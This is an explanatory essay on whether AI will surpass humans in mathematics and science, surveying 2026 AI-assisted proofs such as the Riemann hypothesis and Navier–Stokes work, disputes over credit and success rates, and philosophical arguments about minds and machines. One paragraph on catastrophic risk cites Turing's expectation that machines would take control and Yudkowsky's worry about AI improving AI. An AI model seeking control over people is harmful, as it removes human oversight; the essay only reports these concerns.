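# Will AI surpass humans in mathematics and science? The arguments and the evidence

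## What it would mean for humans to be surpassed

Throughout recorded history, people have produced the world's mathematics and science. Instruments and computers extended what they could see and calculate, but people chose the problems and had the ideas. This stopped being entirely true in 2026, when language models, the kind of artificial intelligence (AI) behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, began to settle problems that had defeated mathematicians for decades. In November, a mathematician working with Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, which had been the most famous open problem in mathematics. Mathematicians, philosophers and AI researchers now disagree about whether AI will surpass humans in research, and much of the disagreement arises because they mean different things by "surpass".

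### Proofs and the programs that check them

A conjecture is a mathematical statement that nobody has yet proved or disproved, usually one that many mathematicians believe. The Riemann hypothesis was a conjecture from 1859 until November 2026. It concerns prime numbers, such as 2, 3, 5, 7 and 11, which have no factors except one and themselves. The mathematician Kit Yates (2026) explains in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that nobody can predict the next prime from the ones before it, but mathematicians can predict how common primes should be on average. The hypothesis is that the real distribution never strays too far from that expectation.

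A proof is an argument that starts from statements mathematicians already accept and shows, step by step, that a new statement must be true. Checking individual cases isn't enough, because the next case might fail. For example, any two even numbers can be written as 2a and 2b, where a and b are whole numbers. Their sum is 2a + 2b = 2(a + b), which is also twice a whole number. This proves that two even numbers always add up to an even number, even though there are infinitely many pairs to check. Once a conjecture has a proof, mathematicians call it a theorem. A single counterexample, a case where the conjecture fails, disproves it.

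The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede write in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that proofs in journals often leave out steps, rely on what the community already knows, and contain small mistakes. The standard reason for trusting them anyway is that somebody could, in principle, spell out every step. A formal proof does spell out every step, in a computer language. In the even-number example, it would have to define "even" and cite the law that turns 2a + 2b into 2(a + b). A program can then check the whole proof mechanically, without understanding it.

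People write and check formal proofs with software called a proof assistant, and Lean is the one most used in AI mathematics. In *Riemann con leche* (2026), Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, describes its core as a small trusted component, the kernel, that must check every proof before Lean's users consider it sound. Since the kernel might itself contain a bug, Lean's developers also recommend running a proof through several checkers that other people wrote independently.

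On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of the AI company Anthropic released a formal proof of the Riemann hypothesis, 17 million lines long. A day later, the volunteers behind Lean and its shared library of mathematics, Mathlib, certified it. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists four checks. Experts had already vetted the wording of the hypothesis in Mathlib. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem at the end of Alpöge's code was exactly Mathlib's statement, and a range of checkers written in different programming languages accepted the proof. Mathematicians can therefore be sure that a result is true before anyone has read the argument for it, which was not possible for most of the history of mathematics.

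### How a language model does research

A language model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers. Developers first train it to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in an enormous body of text, adjusting the numbers slightly after each guess to make the right continuation more likely. They then train it on tasks, rewarding answers that people rate highly and answers that a computer verifies as correct, such as the solution to a mathematics problem or code that passes its tests. The model learns the methods of number theory from this text and practice, without developers programming them in.

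A trained model by itself only continues a text. Developers run it as an agent by putting it in a loop. The model writes an action, such as a command to run a calculation or fetch a research paper. Ordinary software carries out the command and adds the result to the text. The model then writes its next action, and so on for hours or days. An agent can also start copies of itself and give them parts of the job.

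Anthropic published an unusually full account of one such run in August 2026. Jarred Sumner, an employee who is not a mathematician, asked an unreleased version of Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis. Claude tried 650 ideas, none of which worked, and Sumner told it to try again. Over the next day and a half, Claude coordinated about 60 copies of itself, which ran 2,400 commands, wrote hundreds of small programs and refereed one another's work. Sumner mostly sent messages such as "keep going". The agents did not prove the hypothesis, but they improved a related result. The hypothesis is that certain points, the zeros of a function, all lie on one line. Mathematicians had worked for decades to show that at least 41.6% of them do. Claude raised this lower bound to 67.2% by combining results that human mathematicians had already published.

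### One conjecture with many blanks

Whether AI surpassed humans in that episode depends on what one counts. *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, by the mathematician Terence Tao (2026), states an "AI Capability Conjecture" that leaves these choices open. It predicts that before long some AI tools, for some amount of money and under some degree of human supervision, will manage some research-level tasks in some fields, with some success rate and to some standard of quality. Each way of specifying these terms gives a different conjecture. Tao writes that mathematicians can largely carry on as before if even the weak versions turn out to be false, but that this becomes very hard if the strongest are true.

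The cases of 2026 differ greatly, for example in cost. First Proof, an independent project, collects research problems whose contributors know the solutions but have never put them online. Tao reports that four AI systems tried ten problems from its second batch, and expert referees passed at least one solution to seven of them. The computing cost tens to hundreds of dollars per problem. By contrast, OpenAI's September result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, reportedly took up to 10,000 agents and many millions of dollars, according to the Princeton mathematician Sergiu Klainerman in *AI will not make mathematicians obsolete* (2026).

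Supervision varies as much. Sumner supplied encouragement but no mathematics, while Alpöge supplied a good deal of mathematics. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), reproduces much of Alpöge's announcement. In it, Alpöge describes setting the line of attack, combining two quite different ideas that had worked in a simplified setting, and then finding the right setting in which to repeat the trick for the real problem. After that, Alpöge wrote, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". People can therefore agree on every fact and still differ on whether to say that AI proved the Riemann hypothesis or that a mathematician proved it with AI.

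The success rate is usually the hardest detail to find. Tao complains that companies announce their successes but not their failures, and often leave out how many attempts they made, how much help people gave and how much computing they used. An AI proof of a famous theorem therefore shows that AI can succeed at least once, but gives little indication of how often. First Proof is more informative because its organisers fixed the problems in advance and counted the failures. It tested models that were public in May 2026, so its score of seven out of ten applies to older systems than the ones behind the autumn's results.

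Two winners of the 2026 Fields Medal, perhaps the most prestigious prize in mathematics, show how much forecasts can differ depending on which tasks people have in mind. Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*, a report from that summer's world congress, describes both their views. Jacob Tsimerman expected AI "very shortly" to be "robustly superhuman at what professional mathematicians currently do". Yu Deng expected AI to help mathematicians and not replace them, with people inventing new theories and frameworks while AI handled the technical details. He added that people would keep redefining what counts as a technical detail. Much of this is compatible, since AI could become superhuman at what mathematicians do now and still leave them work if their job changes. They disagreed about whether people would keep the work of theory-building,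 the invention of new definitions and frameworks. Tsimerman doubted it, pointing out that sceptics had earlier said a model that could talk would never do mathematics, and then that one that could win contests would never do research.

### Three claims that go by one name

"AI surpasses humans" can mean several things, some much stronger than others. The weakest claim, that AI beats humans at some research tasks, is no longer in serious doubt. In May 2026, for example, an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which had been open for 80 years. The conjecture concerns how many pairs among a given number of points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart.

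A much larger claim is that AI working alone does the research of a whole field better than humans working alone. This is what people ordinarily mean by humans being surpassed in a field. Yates believes that people will look back on the Riemann proof as the moment they realised AI had overtaken them in mathematics. The proof alone cannot show this, because Alpöge took part in the work. Work that AI did without expert help is better evidence, and there is plenty of it. In *Mathematics of the Future*, the mathematicians Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) write that models can now produce a decent and sometimes excellent result within an hour, with little or no human intervention. But a field's research also includes posing good problems and building theories, and neither First Proof nor a list of solved conjectures measures those.

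AI can sensibly be said to work alone when no person contributes ideas during the research itself. Every model has learned from centuries of human mathematics, and Claude's August result was assembled from published human work, but human researchers also learn from the literature and can still be said to work alone. It can be hard to establish whether a person contributed ideas during the research. Scientific American reported in September 2026 that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had accused OpenAI of taking up the Navier–Stokes problem after learning of a method that he and Alpöge were using on a related problem. OpenAI denied it.

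The strongest claim is that human help would add nothing. In *The Dialectical Theorem*, the mathematicians Koberda and Kontorovich (2026) call a version of this the Solved Axiom, under which an AI can solve alone any problem that it can solve with a human. Their example is chess, where people once held "centaur" tournaments between teams of a human and a computer. Computers then became so strong that a team tended to lose whenever its human departed from the computer's recommended move. Neither author thinks mathematics has reached this point. They assume the axiom to see what would follow, and Kontorovich argues that people would want human experts even then.

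One of the last two claims implies the other. Humans working with AI can always ignore it, so together they can solve every problem that humans can solve alone. Under the Solved Axiom, AI alone can solve every problem they can solve together, so it can also solve every problem that humans can solve alone. The reverse does not follow. AI could outdo every unaided mathematician in a field and still solve more problems with a mathematician's suggestions, much as a chess computer could once gain from a human partner.

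The axiom also covers only what AI can solve. If it held, a person's advice might still make the work faster or cheaper, or lead to a more interesting problem. Koberda therefore proposes a wider form, in which AI also explains its results and chooses what to study next better than any human, and runs its own research programme better and faster than any human team. Only something like this wider form would mean that human help no longer improves AI's work.

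### Reasons that would last and reasons that would not

If humans keep the lead in some kind of research for now, the reason might be principled or practical. A principled reason would hold however good the technology became. It could come from a theorem about what machines can compute, if the theorem applied to machines and not to minds. It could also come from the meaning of a word: if nothing counts as a proof unless people can understand it, no machine can produce a proof that is beyond human understanding. A practical reason would be a bottleneck in time, money, data or equipment, such as the millions of dollars spent on the Navier–Stokes result or the months that a laboratory may need to grow cells. Bottlenecks can matter for decades, but they don't rule out AI eventually surpassing humans.

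A simple test is to ask whether the obstacle would remain if computing were free, models were far better than today's and every experiment were instant. Many confident statements about AI give neither kind of reason. When mathematicians say that AI is not good at theory-building, they are describing the models they have used, and such descriptions go out of date. Greg Burnham of the research group Epoch AI told Understanding AI in August that AI might stop short of really novel ideas or might get past that point, and that the evidence so far fitted both possibilities. Forecasts based on past results have also done badly. A week before the Riemann proof, the forecasting site Metaculus still gave 2035 as the expected date, though Mowshowitz notes that many forecasters there are slow to update.

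People also confuse producing results with the other things people do with them. The leading producer in a field is whoever makes most of its important new results, and others may pay for the work, judge it, enjoy it or use it. Tao lists goals of mathematics that include understanding the world, training the next generation and making things of lasting beauty, and he treats finding a proof as only the first stage of solving a problem properly. For a long time progress on one goal brought progress on the others, so nobody had to say which one mattered. AI can now advance one of them far ahead of the rest. Etingof and Gerovitch accept this and advise mathematicians to concentrate on understanding and judgement, and not to compete with machines in producing theorems at all. Their advice is about what mathematicians should do next and concedes the lead in production, so someone who accepts it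 may agree entirely with Tsimerman about what AI will be able to do.

The question also comes up in discussions of catastrophic risk, because humans have controlled the world by out-thinking everything else in it. Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, suggested in 1951 that thinking machines would before long surpass human abilities and that people should expect them at some stage to take control. Research is among the hardest kinds of thinking that people do, so losing the lead there would be a sign that the wider advantage is going. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI for decades, called the Riemann hypothesis the "coal mine canary" that people had named in advance. In the passage that Mowshowitz quotes, Yudkowsky worries that whatever method makes AI very good at things with a definite test may also make it good at building better AI. A proof about prime numbers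 is harmless in itself, and it does not show that a system would seek control or could get it. Still, Tsimerman took the risk seriously enough to announce a move to OpenAI's safety team just after receiving the Fields Medal.

There are five main views on whether anything keeps humans ahead of AI. The first is that nothing does, because research is work that brains happen to do and machines will come to do it better. The second is that logic does, because theorems about the limits of formal systems and computation apply to machines but not to human minds. The third is that originality does. Klainerman writes that AI can find a needle once someone else has built the haystack, but choosing which haystacks to build remains human work. The fourth is that verification does, because a machine's results cannot count as knowledge until people have checked them. The fifth, held by De Toffoli and Duede,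 is that mathematics consists in human understanding, so a machine can produce many certified theorems without doing what mathematicians were trying to do.

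## What AI systems have proved in mathematics

All five views have to account for the same results, most of them from the second half of 2026. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, calls the half-year from May to November the craziest in the history of mathematics. A list of solved problems doesn't settle much, because the results differ in what people asked the system to do, how much of the mathematics they supplied, and how much the computing cost.

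### From contest problems to research problems

In the summer of 2025 the best evidence still came from a competition for school students. Contestants at the International Mathematical Olympiad get six problems and two sessions of four and a half hours. In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that its language model had solved five of that year's problems, scoring 35 points out of 42, the minimum for a gold medal. The models kept to the contestants' time limits and worked in ordinary English, both in reading the problems and in writing the proofs. A year earlier Google DeepMind's systems had reached silver-medal standard, but people had first translated the problems into the formal language Lean, and the systems had needed up to three days for some of them.

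Performance on olympiad problems is a poor guide to research ability. The people who set these problems know that a solution exists and that a gifted teenager can find it in an hour or two, but mathematicians have no such assurance about a research problem. First Proof, the independent test described earlier, is closer to research because its problems come from mathematicians' own work and the solutions cannot have been in a model's training data. Each batch has ten problems.

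The first batch of ten problems came out in February 2026, and AI companies tried it under their own rules. OpenAI at first thought that an internal model had probably solved six, then dropped one after outside experts found its proof was wrong. It also said that staff had sometimes suggested retrying a strategy that looked promising, and had chosen the best of several attempts at some problems. OpenAI tried to be open about this, but saying that the model solved five problems still slightly overstates what it did.

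Expert referees graded the answers to the second batch of First Proof problems. The score of seven out of ten given earlier combines the results of four AI systems. A problem counted if any of them solved it, so the best single system may have solved fewer than seven. The problems are also easier than most open questions because someone had already proved each one. This means that every statement was known to be true and provable with existing methods.

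### Three old questions, May to August 2026

Erdős's unit distance conjecture was the first well-known open problem solved by a language model. OpenAI announced on 20 May that an internal model had disproved it. The conjecture concerns how many pairs among n points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Points spaced evenly along a line give n − 1 pairs. Erdős showed in 1946 that a suitable square grid gives more, with a count that grows slightly faster than n. He conjectured that no arrangement could do much better, so that for any fixed exponent above 1, such as 1.01 or 1.001, the count would stay below n to that power once n was large enough. The model found a way to place more and more points so that the count stays above one such power of n. According to OpenAI, the model produced the disproof itself, and mathematicians then checked and explained it.

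Smithsonian magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports that on 19 July Levent Alpöge, an expert mathematician, used Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. The conjecture concerns maps that use polynomials to send each point to a new point. For example, the map that sends (x, y) to (x + y², y) slides every point sideways by the square of its height, and the map that sends (x, y) to (x − y², y) slides it back. The Jacobian determinant measures how much a map stretches area or volume near each point, and for the first map it equals 1 everywhere. The conjecture was that whenever a polynomial map's determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, another polynomial map undoes it. A counterexample is much easier to check than to find. One calculates the determinant to confirm that it is the same nonzero number everywhere, then shows that the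 map sends two different points to the same place, which means that no map can undo it.

A month later Alpöge and Claude settled a question that Heinz Hopf had posed in 1947. Kakaes explains in *Transformation*, a Quanta Magazine dispatch on mathematics and AI, that mathematicians wanted to know which spheres have a "complex structure". A sphere has one if it can be divided into pieces whose points are labelled with complex numbers (numbers of the form a + bi, where i × i = −1) so that the labels fit together smoothly where pieces meet. The ordinary two-dimensional sphere has a complex structure. Hopf ruled out dimensions four and eight, and by 1951 others had ruled out ten and above, which left only six. An influential 1996 paper asserted that the six-dimensional sphere had no complex structure. On 23 August Alpöge announced that it does, in a paper of nearly 100 pages written with Claude.

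The announcement also showed that mathematicians may still have work to do after the AI has finished. Mohammed Abouzaid, a geometer at Stanford, called the paper "so poorly written that it will take a while to check", and Alpöge agreed. Phillip Engel of the University of Illinois in Chicago wrote a note streamlining the argument and did the calculations needed to be convinced of it, and Boris Alexeev at OpenAI formally proved a version of the statement. Engel told Kakaes that without AI, "Maybe we all would have died not knowing the answer".

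Claude's August result on the zeros of the zeta function, for which Jarred Sumner supplied only encouragement, reversed this order, with experts taking part only after the agents had finished the research. Anthropic says that Claude volunteered to write up its findings and recommended that a human number theorist check them. Alpöge and a colleague, Ralph Furman, then examined how the work related to earlier papers, while Claude and another employee produced a Lean version.

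### Navier–Stokes and the dispute over credit

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law of motion to a fluid. Engineers and physicists have used them since the 19th century without knowing whether a smooth flow can "blow up", meaning that the fluid reaches infinite speed at some point. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this question one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million. One version lets an outside force push the fluid, provided that the force is mathematically smooth.

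Mathematicians had made a great deal of progress on the problem before any AI was used. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, Luis Martínez-Zoroa and Diego Córdoba, two mathematicians in Spain, had developed a strategy that few others were using. They build an infinite sequence of layers, each a well-behaved solution, that blows up when all the layers are combined. The force driving each layer is smooth, but the combined force is rough, so the construction fell short of what the prize required. The remaining task was to find a sequence of layers whose combined force is smooth.

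Two teams took that step with AI. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had been working privately with Alpöge on the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without friction, using models from several companies. Progress was slow for most of a year, but in mid-August they had a proof of blow-up with a smooth force, which Lean verified on 22 August. Buckmaster described the first AI-written proof that Alpöge sent him as "the most horrendous I have ever read".

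OpenAI then heard rumours that the pair had solved a Millennium Prize problem, and ran an unreleased model on related problems. Nearly 100 agents worked on the Euler equations for about 50 hours and found a proof. About 10,000 agents then worked on the Navier–Stokes equations with a smooth force, exchanging almost five million messages and finding a proof in 88 hours. Another model took 17 more hours to translate the proof into Lean. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI put the computing cost at several million dollars. The Navier–Stokes run used about 880,000 agent-hours, equivalent to one agent working continuously for roughly a century, at a few dollars per agent-hour.

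OpenAI announced the result on 8 September, and the two sides disagree about how independent it was of Buckmaster and Alpöge's work. OpenAI concedes that they were first with the Euler result but claims priority for Navier–Stokes. Buckmaster was suspicious because the agents had used a smooth outside force, as he and Alpöge had, an approach hardly anyone else was attempting. In Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*, Bubeck accepts that the Navier–Stokes method resembles theirs but says that the agents solved the Euler problem by quite different means. He denies any influence: "We did not use their prompt or proofs to prompt our models". His denial did not settle whether the model had learned from Buckmaster's sessions with OpenAI's coding tool, where he had been putting his drafts. *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, September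 2026) reports OpenAI's reply that his prompts from the preceding two months could not have influenced the model. Buckmaster wrote that he did not know whether OpenAI had used his data.

How much OpenAI's own staff contributed is also in question. Buckmaster says that on a call two days before the announcement, he was first told that the model had simply been given the problem. Later in the call, he was told instead that a whole team had worked on it, had begun with the version without an outside force, and had given the model easier problems first.

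OpenAI's agents closed the last gap in a research programme that two people had designed and published. They did so by themselves if OpenAI is right about the data, and with help from unpublished work if it's wrong. Either way, OpenAI started with valuable information, since a rumour that a problem has been solved is a good reason to spend several million dollars on it. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the prize problem, called Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story.

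On 20 November, Buckmaster and Alpöge released a proof that Navier–Stokes solutions can blow up with no outside force. They also wrote a companion proof for the Euler equations with Matei Coiculescu. Terence Tao (November 2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity...*, describes both proofs as heavily AI-assisted. Both have computer-checkable versions.

### The October release

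On 6 October OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts at once, all by an unreleased model. *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* (Retraction Watch, October 2026) reports that the manuscripts contained solutions to, or progress on, 372 mathematics problems, and that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day over a sign error. Williams puts the number of significant results at 706 and says mathematicians now call the event "The Drop".

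The number of problems a model tried is usually unavailable, but Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026) gives it here as about 4,000, mostly with a single prompt each. The model therefore succeeded on about 9% of them, or 372 problems.

The rate is probably a low estimate of what the model could do with more effort, since it reflects single prompts. The Riemann run in August produced nothing until Sumner told Claude to try again, and the Navier–Stokes proof took thousands of agents several days. Attempts are also easy to repeat. A mathematician who solved one open problem in eleven would have a fine career but could try perhaps a few dozen in a lifetime, while the model tried thousands.

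The rate for complete solutions is lower, because the 372 include problems on which the model only made progress. *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (Xena Project, November 2026) reports that about 45% of the papers came with computer-checkable proof code. For the rest, people have to check the proofs by reading them, and three withdrawals in one day don't show how many errors a slower reading would find.

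The 4,000 problems also vary widely in difficulty. Some have defeated generations of specialists, while others are open only because nobody has spent a week on them. An AI could solve 9% of them by answering neglected questions without solving any of the hard ones. No human figure exists for comparison, because no team of mathematicians has worked through the same list.

The one-in-eleven score is lower than First Proof's seven out of ten partly because the problems were different. People had already solved the First Proof problems, and four systems contributed to that score. The one-in-eleven score is for a single model on unsolved problems, some of which may be beyond the reach of present methods. Neither score is a general success rate for AI in mathematics.

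### The Riemann hypothesis

In August, after Claude's result on the zeros, Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* said that the Riemann hypothesis itself was no closer to being solved than it had been the week before. Alpöge's timeline for the proof starts less than two months after that article.

The hypothesis is about the zeta function, which begins as the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ and so on, and which mathematicians extend to nearly all complex numbers s. The points where the function equals zero, called its zeros, determine how far the prime numbers stray from their average distribution. Each zero adds a ripple to the count of primes, and the larger the zero's real part (the a in a + bi), the faster its ripple grows. Bernhard Riemann conjectured that every zero has real part exactly 1/2, apart from a family that mathematicians already understood.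 This keeps the ripples as small as they can be. For example, there are 78,498 primes below one million, and the standard estimate is about 78,628. If the hypothesis is true, the estimate cannot be off by more than about 550 there, and a similar limit holds for every larger number, growing only slightly faster than the number's square root. Yates notes that mathematicians had proved hundreds of results of the form "if the Riemann hypothesis is true, then...", whose conclusions are now theorems.

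According to Alpöge's own note, which is the main evidence on who did what, he chose the line of attack and the setting, and Claude "far outpaced" him near the finish. Mowshowitz adds that the note's timeline runs from 6 October, when OpenAI announced a result about "Stepanov determinants", to 16 November. So the starting point was an AI result that a competitor announced on the day of the big release.

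Alpöge gives one example of what Claude contributed. Stepanov had found a way to prove an analogue of the Riemann hypothesis in which one counts the points on a curve. He built a polynomial with a repeated zero at each of those points, as x⁵ has a zero repeated five times at x = 0. A polynomial of degree d has at most d zeros, counting repeats. If it has N zeros, each repeated M times, then N × M is at most d, so N is at most d/M. More repeats therefore give a tighter limit on the number of points.

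Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of a repeated zero, because repetition is defined using derivatives and a whole number cannot be differentiated. Alpöge and Claude decided to imitate repetition with a chain of "theta lifts", operations that turn highly symmetric functions of one kind into functions of another. For a sum over the primes up to X, Claude suggested making the length of the chain the square root of X. Alpöge expected this suggestion to astonish other mathematicians.

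Liu (2026), in *On a complete written proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, shows why the length of the chain matters. The proof estimates a certain determinant from above and below. The upper estimate includes the error in the prime sum multiplied by the length of the chain, so comparing the two estimates limits the size of that product. Dividing by a chain length of about √x leaves an error of roughly 1/√x, and any zero to the right of the critical line would produce a bigger error. Liu's chain has a length of √x rounded up to a power of two, so the rewritten proof keeps Claude's suggestion. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, credits the whole idea of the chain to Claude. Alpöge more carefully credits the chain to "us" and its length to Claude.

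Alpöge writes that he has not yet mastered large parts of the argument. He and Claude drafted a prose version of more than 250,000 pages, which he decided not to publish. He released the Lean code instead, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it within a day.

Other people quickly shortened the argument. By the end of November, Liu had written out a proof of the generalised hypothesis, which covers a larger family of functions related to the zeta function. The proof takes just under 700 pages, follows Sernau's shorter arrangement of Alpöge's construction, and relies only on published mathematics, not on the Lean code. Liu acknowledges help from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models with drafting, reasoning and auditing, and thanks a human colleague for spotting an error. On 29 November, Liu and the AI company AxiomMath separately released proofs for another family, the zeta functions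 of certain number systems that extend the fractions. Alpöge had expected in his announcement that this extension would need more time, but it took nine days.

Marcus (2026) argues in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* that the solution needed extensive guidance from an exceptional mathematician and that, as far as he can tell, current AI could not have found it alone. The first claim is well supported, since Alpöge says the same in his own account. The second is a guess, because nobody has reported an experiment that tests it. The closest is the August run, which failed, but it used about 60 copies of Claude for a day and a half. OpenAI used more than 160 times as many agents on Navier–Stokes for over twice as long. Marcus also describes months of joint work, but the timeline in the note covers less than six weeks.

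Alessandro Maria Masullo had been writing his own proof of the Riemann hypothesis without AI and, according to Williams, had shared it with other mathematicians months before Alpöge's announcement. The draft runs to more than 900 pages, and Mowshowitz reports that Masullo himself says it is far from ready and has a number of problems. If Masullo can repair it, an unaided person will have come close to proving the hypothesis first. That would weaken any claim that the proof was beyond human reach, though it would hardly affect the comparison of speed.

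The cost of the proof is unknown. Grey Enlightenment's *You couldn’t have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026), a post on a personal blog, points out that Alpöge works for a company with enormous computing resources and has not disclosed how much computing the proof used.

### Two theorems about computers

Early in November a startup called Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns the advantage of quantum computers over ordinary ones. When a long input has a special structure, a quantum computer can answer some yes-or-no questions about it with exponentially fewer reads of the input than an ordinary computer needs. The theorem implies that quantum computers cannot have this exponential advantage on most random inputs.

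After a few reads, the chance that a quantum computer answers "yes" is a low-degree polynomial in the bits of the input. The Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture was that every such polynomial, unless it is nearly constant, depends noticeably on at least one bit. If so, an ordinary computer can read that bit, then the most influential remaining bit, and so on until it can estimate the answer, without vastly more reads than the quantum computer. *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups*, by The Quantum Insider (November 2026), reports that the startup's research system, running a non-public Anthropic model, found the proof on the third day of a run. Scott Aaronson, one of the two people who made the conjecture, writes in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (November 2026) that Lean has certified the proof and that human experts have gone through it and understood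 it.

The second result is an algorithm for finding a minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects every point in a network at the lowest total cost, such as the least cable that joins a set of towns. In 1995 three computer scientists found a method whose running time grows only in proportion to the number of possible links, but it relies on random choices. On 23 November Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted the first such algorithm that uses no randomness.

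Aaronson's blog post *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026) quotes the three computer scientists' description of how they got the result. They say the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", by OpenAI's model 6.2 Astra, with "minimal human intellectual intervention". The three verified, simplified and clarified the argument. Their account is unusually good evidence of how much humans contributed, because authors normally have reason to overstate their own part.

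### Which results AI reached alone

The previous section counted AI as working alone when no person contributes ideas during the research. By that standard, AI worked alone at the olympiad, on the zeta zeros and, according to OpenAI, on the unit distance conjecture. The minimum spanning tree algorithm comes very close to meeting the standard. The Aaronson–Ambainis proof seems to meet it, since people built the research system but the system found the proof. Most of the October results also seem to meet it, because a single prompt left little room for human help. The Navier–Stokes result meets it only if one accepts OpenAI's side of the dispute, and even then people arranged the warm-up problems.

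Experts took part in the work on the Jacobian counterexample, the complex structure on the six-dimensional sphere, the August proof for the Euler equations, the Riemann hypothesis and the unforced Navier–Stokes proof. These include the most famous result, but they are weak evidence that the hardest problems still need a mathematician, because Alpöge worked on all five. He is very good at working with these models, and he also works for a company that builds them. Nobody outside can separate what his judgement added from what his access to models and computing added. His successes are also little evidence of what an ordinary professor with a subscription could do.

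Tao's complaint that companies publish their successes and not their failures applies to some of these results more than others. OpenAI's October release included an approximate number of attempts. Anthropic disclosed the 650 ideas that failed in August. OpenAI gave the number of agents, the hours and a rough cost for Navier–Stokes. Nobody has disclosed the computing used for the Riemann proof, or published a list of the other famous problems on which the same people and models made no progress.

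These gaps cannot make a checked theorem false, but they make it harder to judge the system that proved it. A system that proves two of the five famous conjectures it tries is more remarkable than one that proves two of five hundred, but in either case the company would announce two proofs.

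## The case that nothing reserves research for humans

The first of the five views starts from ordinary facts about the brain. The brain consists of matter, and it does mathematics. If one arrangement of matter can do mathematics, others should be able to, and it would be surprising if evolution had happened to produce the best possible one. Alan Turing made most of this argument in 1950 and 1951, before any computer had proved a theorem. The statistician I. J. Good added in 1965 that machines would probably go far beyond people, and the philosopher David Chalmers set out a version in numbered premises in 2010. Combined and applied to research, their arguments come down to four premises:

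1. The human brain is a physical system, and it does mathematics and science.
2. Other physical systems can do what the brain does.
3. The human brain is not the best possible system for doing research.
4. People will keep improving machines unless something stops them.

If all four premises are true, machines will eventually do research better than people, unless something stops their development first. The argument does not establish when. Anyone who thinks humans will always be better at research has to reject at least one premise or argue that producing results is not the purpose of research.

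### The brain is a physical system

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, supports this premise with biology. Every organ of the body appears to be a machine, meaning a complex system whose parts interact according to laws, and he sees no reason to make an exception for the brain. Injuries and drugs change how people think, as one would expect if the brain does the thinking.

In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, Klainerman (2026) disagrees. He accepts that thinking depends on the brain but denies that the brain fully explains it. He compares the brain to a radio, which stops playing music when its circuits are damaged, even though the music comes from somewhere else. He also argues that people can't see or touch mathematical objects, yet these objects constrain their reasoning as firmly as physical objects constrain their actions. He concludes that mathematics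 is part of a reality larger than the physical world, and that the mind explores this reality.

The radio analogy supports Klainerman's limited point that depending on a mechanism is different from being fully explained by it. But someone who took a radio apart would find an aerial carrying currents that the rest of the circuit did not produce. Neuroscientists have found nothing like this in the brain. If mathematical ideas came from outside the physical world, at some point between having an idea and writing it down, nerve cells would have to fire in ways that their physical surroundings did not cause.

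Klainerman also compares the mind to software. A program needs hardware to run, but describing the hardware doesn't explain the program's logic or meaning. This is true, but the same program can run on many kinds of hardware. If minds are like programs, that is a reason to think something other than a brain could do mathematics.

The premise is also a weaker claim than it may look. Chalmers is best known for arguing that physical science cannot fully explain consciousness, but he still defends the argument in this section because he measures intelligence by what a system does. The mind could have a non-physical part even if the brain produced every line of a proof by physical means. That part would block the argument only if it did some of the mathematics. The results of 2026 make it hard to believe that finding proofs requires such a part, unless Claude also has access to a non-physical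 reality. Klainerman could answer that language models borrow this access from the people whose writing they learned from, and that only people can reach new concepts. He would then have given up the claim that finding proofs takes more than a physical system, and the dispute would be about originality.

Turing (1950) worried about a different threat to the premise, telepathy. He thought the statistical evidence for it was "overwhelming" and the objection based on it quite strong, because telepathy would not fit known physics. That evidence did not hold up under later scrutiny. But Turing was right that the premise is an empirical claim, which reliable telepathy would refute.

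### Other physical systems can do what the brain does

Turing believed this mainly because of a property of digital computers that he called universality. Some machines move in steps between a limited number of states, like a wheel that clicks between three positions. A table can list the next state of such a machine for every state and input. A computer that stores the table can work out what the machine would do and print the same answers. With enough storage and speed, one computer can therefore imitate any machine of this kind, and only the program has to change. In a BBC radio talk of May 1951, *Can Digital Computers Think?*, Turing concluded that if brains are a sort of machine, a suitably programmed computer will behave like a brain.

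He admitted in the same talk that listeners could reasonably challenge his assumptions. One was that it is possible, at least in principle, to calculate what a brain will do. The physicist Arthur Eddington had argued that quantum mechanics rules this out. Another difficulty, which Turing had discussed in 1950, is that nerve cells vary continuously rather than switching between discrete states.

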